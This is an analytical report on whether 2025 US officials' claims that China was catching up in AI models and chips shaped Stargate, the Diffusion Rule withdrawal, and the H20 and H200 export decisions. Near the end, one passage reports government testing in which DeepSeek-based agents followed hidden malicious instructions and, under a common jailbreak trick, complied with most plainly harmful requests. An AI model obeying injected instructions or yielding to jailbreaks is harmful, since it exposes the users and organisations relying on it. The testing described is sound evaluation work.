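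Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department sounded less worried when he told Congress that he estimated Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, though he still warned against "a false sense of security". He expected most of the chips to stay in China, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

By September the White House was judging the race mostly by the share of the world's computing and software that runs on American technology. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, an adviser who worked for Sacks, defended selling older chips to China, arguing that the sales took revenue from Huawei. Someone who defines the race this way can favour selling chips whether Chinese models are two or twelve months behind.

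### Were they wrong at the time?

The table compares the main statements with the evidence closest to them in date. The model lags are calculated from Epoch AI's scores for models that were on the market by then, with score gaps converted to time at Epoch's usual rate of 14 points a year.

| Date in 2025 | Official | Belief | Subject | Evidence from the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Sacks | Three to six months | Models | About four months for R1, or eight by Fist's estimate |
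| 10 June | Sacks | Three to six months | Models | About six months in June, two to four by August |
| 20 June | Sacks | One and a half to two years | Chips | More than two years for a single chip |
| 12 June | Kessler | 200,000 Huawei chips in 2025 | Chips | Outside estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 |
| 10 September | Kratsios | Gap closing since 2020 | AI in general | Arena gap down from 9.3% to 1.7% in the year to February 2025 |
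| 30 September | Lutnick | DeepSeek "trailing far behind" | Models | At least eight months for DeepSeek, much less for Alibaba |
| December | Unnamed officials | Huawei's best system equals Nvidia's | Chips | Equal output only with five times as many chips |

A reasonable guess is that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones in June, since DeepSeek's R1 in January and V3.1 in August both scored below OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. Alibaba's new model cut the lag to about two months in July, and GPT-5 widened it to about four in August. Sacks's range covers most of these estimates.

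Officials who believed the gap in models was small were therefore roughly right. Sacks claimed that people had overestimated the gap until R1 came out. "Before DeepSeek, people thought that Chinese AI models were years behind", he said, according to The Japan Times, and then they realised the gap was only months. If that fairly describes Washington in 2024, the panic of January 2025 left officials better informed about models.

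Catch-up claims were less accurate about chips, and the error grew during the year. On 18 September, Huawei published a plan for its chips up to 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations found that, under this plan, Huawei would not make a chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027. Nvidia had released the H200 in March 2024, more than three and a half years earlier. Huawei had an incentive to make its plan look good, which makes the admission more credible. Earlier in the year, its founder had also conceded that its chips were a generation behind the best American ones, according to TechSpot.

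### Stargate

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate with Trump on 21 January 2025, one day after DeepSeek released R1 and six days before the selloff. The $100 billion project was too large to have been planned in a day. In March 2024, press reports had described a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate, then planned by Microsoft and OpenAI. Construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already under way when the project was announced.

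The catch-up claims of late January could still have changed what the partners did next, but anyone who believed that a model as good as o1 cost $6 million had a reason to build less, not more. Trump drew that conclusion on 27 January, when he said companies could spend less and get the same result. The partners went ahead anyway. Rivalry with China in general may have made it easier for a president to stand beside the project, but that rivalry was already an old theme in Washington. The money was also private, so there was no large federal decision to distort.

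Catch-up claims almost certainly did not cause Stargate. Confidence in this can be high, because the dates rule out most of the alternatives.

### The Diffusion Rule

Companies were due to start complying with the Biden administration's rule on 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. The deadline explains the timing of the withdrawal better than any Chinese model does, since DeepSeek released nothing that month until after the decision.

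Sacks did connect the decision with China. He said in June that the rule had "made diffusion a bad word", and that the spread of American technology should be a good one. Zuhair, writing for Wccftech, reported that Sacks cited Huawei's sales of telecoms equipment to Gulf states and warned that Chinese competitors would take over if Washington held its own companies back. This argument is about chips and adoption, and has little to do with the three-to-six-month estimate for models. That estimate might even support a stricter rule, because a few thousand smuggled chips could help a close rival.

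Fear of competition from Huawei abroad was probably exaggerated for 2025. Kessler estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips and keep most of them in China, leaving very few for a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Sacks could reply that he was worried about the next five years, and that customers who feel unwelcome start looking for other suppliers long before those suppliers are ready. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on Huawei having caught up.

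The other causes look stronger than the catch-up claims. On 20 January, the day R1 came out, Trump signed a trade memorandum that ordered a review of export controls (*Cantwell Opening Remarks During Howard Lutnick’s Nomination Hearing for Secretary of Commerce*, 2025). Lutnick cited the memorandum when senators asked him in writing how he would get AI controls right (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). The rule was Biden's, and Jensen Huang disliked it, as PC Gamer noted, and so did OpenAI. The week it was rescinded, Trump was travelling through the Gulf to promote investment and chip deals that the rule would have complicated.

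The administration would very probably have dropped the rule even if R1 had never existed. Fear of Chinese competition seems to have been one sincere reason among several, and it made the decision easier to defend. This second judgement deserves only moderate confidence, because it depends on explanations that Sacks gave afterwards.

### The H20 reversal

The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The case for blaming catch-up claims rests on what officials said at the time. On 15 July, Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said America should take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lutnick defended the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

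These explanations don't account for the change of course. R1 had been public for almost three months when the administration restricted the H20, and Kessler's estimate of Huawei's output, a month before the reversal, gave no new reason for alarm. But the trade dispute had changed since April. China had begun to restrict exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and the two governments spent May and June negotiating over them. Lutnick said in July that officials had made the H20 part of the magnet deal. Huang had also met Trump a few days before Nvidia announced that sales would resume.

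Some officials may have become more worried about Huawei in those three months, since SemiAnalysis described Huawei's 384-chip system only after the April decision and Sacks was warning about the company by June. That worry could have made the H20 easier to trade away, but it probably would not have produced the same result without the magnets. Revenue can't have been the first motive either, because the government did not arrange its share of Nvidia's H20 sales until August.

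The market-share argument is also flawed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. A company that sells everything it makes loses no revenue when a rival sells more. Its market share falls only because the market has grown, and Chinese developers end up with more computing power. Nvidia would have reduced Huawei's revenue only by selling so many chips that Huawei couldn't sell all of its own or had to cut its prices. Officials had Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips, and China had legally received about a million Nvidia chips the year before.

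Judged by their own numbers, officials probably overrated Huawei as a substitute for Nvidia, but trade bargaining explains the reversal better than that mistake does. Confidence in this is moderate to fairly high. It would fall if records of the negotiations showed that officials had meant to restore the sales anyway and used the magnets as an excuse.

### The H200 approval

The decision to allow H200 sales to China is the only one in which officials were directly reported to have relied on a claim that China had caught up. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. The next day, Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reported that he had concluded the sale carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. The report cited one anonymous person familiar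 with the deliberations.

According to that person, officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to exporting all of them. They concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72 and that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips in 2026. They expected American customers to keep an 18-month advantage in the chips they could buy.

Huawei's 384-chip system, CloudMatrix, matches Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips. Comparing the two systems one to one would be fair only if Huawei could build as many as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

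The production forecast is stranger, because in June the administration had expected 200,000 chips for 2025, so a few million in 2026 would be more than a tenfold increase. Bloomberg had separately reported that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials may have had secret intelligence, or they may have counted dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, instead of finished chips. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the fast memory they need. Nobody has shown that officials made this mistake, but it would produce a number about the size of their forecast.

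Even if the forecast had been correct, Huawei would not have matched Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that two million Huawei chips in 2026 would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output that year, and three million would provide roughly 6%.

John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China (2025) made several of these objections in a letter to Lutnick on 12 December. He added that, according to analysts at TechInsights, companies in Taiwan and South Korea had made the 910C's critical parts, so China's own factories might be unable to make the chip in large numbers. He asked Commerce to brief him on its evidence by 15 January. A month after the letter, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that myths about the AI competition had begun to mislead policymakers (FDD's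 *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026)).

Moolenaar and the think tanks wanted tight controls before they saw this evidence, so their estimates deserve some suspicion. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, put American output at twenty times China's in 2025 and at least fifty times in 2026. But Huawei's own published plan supports their estimates of quality, and Kessler's estimate, which came from the administration, supports their estimates of quantity. Evidence that was public when Trump decided shows that the belief Bloomberg's source described was wrong, or at least badly misleading.

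### Did the Huawei claim change the decision?

The evidence that officials held this belief is weaker than it looks. Moolenaar's letter and Tom's Hardware both cite the same Bloomberg story, which relies on one anonymous source. Advisor Perspectives (2025) repeated the claim a week later, with an interview in which Sacks described the H200 as a "lagging" chip that could take market share from Huawei. The source may also have had a motive, since an official who has just approved an unpopular sale would rather explain it as a security judgement than as a favour to a company or a concession to Beijing.

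Semafor reported what seems to be the opposite. Its sources said White House officials did not think Chinese companies had products comparable to those of American cloud providers and AI developers, expected H200 sales to be too small to matter, and saw the sales as a way to slow Huawei down. The two accounts can both be true, because officials could think that Huawei's hardware was close to American hardware but that China's cloud services and models were not close to American ones. But the first account suggests they considered the chip harmless because China already had its equal, while Semafor's suggests they considered it harmless because China was so far behind.

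Trump gave other reasons in public, saying the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025), and the government was to get a quarter of the proceeds. He had discussed export controls with Huang on 3 December (Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025)). He told Xi Jinping about the decision and said Xi had responded well. A Brookings Institution fellow quoted in Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* thought Trump mainly wanted opportunities for American companies without conflict with China.

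Trump's refusal only weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell a version of its newer Blackwell chip suggests that the claim about Huawei did matter. Security arguments could still stop a sale that Nvidia wanted and Beijing might have welcomed. Supporters of the H200 sale had to answer those arguments, and they could do so by saying that Huawei already had a chip as good. The claim may also explain why officials chose the H200 instead of staying with the weaker H20.

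It is somewhat more likely than not that an exaggerated view of Huawei helped win approval for H200 sales to China. The chance that it was decisive is lower, perhaps one in four, because revenue, lobbying and the truce with Xi also pushed toward approval. Confidence in both judgements is low because the only evidence is one anonymous account and a briefing that the public has not seen.

The decision had less effect than either side expected, because Beijing told its companies to hold off. The Council on Foreign Relations had calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. Nvidia shipped only a small fraction of that number.

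### Could more alarm have been better?

Overstating the gap can distort decisions too. Lutnick's claim that "American AI dominates" was at least as imprecise as anything Sacks said. In January 2026 Trump said the United States led China "by a lot", but experts told PolitiFact the lead was a matter of months. An official who believes in a large lead may stop checking where the chips go. Warren and Hawley thought this had already happened before R1, when Commerce allowed H800 sales for a year.

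Alarm about DeepSeek probably also did some good. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its first report covered security as well as performance. When testers hid malicious instructions in a task, software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A hospital or bank choosing a model needs to know this however close Chinese models are to American ones, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

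The April restriction on the H20 may belong in the same category. It came less than three months after Lutnick's promise to get tough, and people who want tight controls would call it a useful result of the panic. If so, catch-up claims pushed chip policy in both directions in the same year, tighter in April and, to a small extent, looser in July and December. That pattern is more consistent with officials using the claims to argue for what they already wanted than with officials being misled by them.

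Sacks is the clearest example of someone whose advice stayed the same as his estimate of China's lag grew. In June 2025 he put the gap at three to six months and warned against too much regulation. In June 2026, after he had left office, he put it at six to nine months and warned against an "FDA for AI", Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

An error of a few months in estimating the gap between models would not have mattered much for most of the four decisions. A large data centre takes longer to build than the whole gap, and a chip sold in 2025 will still be running in 2029. A sensible official would ask how much computing power each country will have by then, so a mistake about Huawei's output could do more damage than a mistake about R1. A few months do matter for defence against hacking. Sacks himself warned in 2026 that Chinese models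 could have advanced cyber abilities within six months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*), and a government that expected twelve months would have half as long as it thought to repair its systems.
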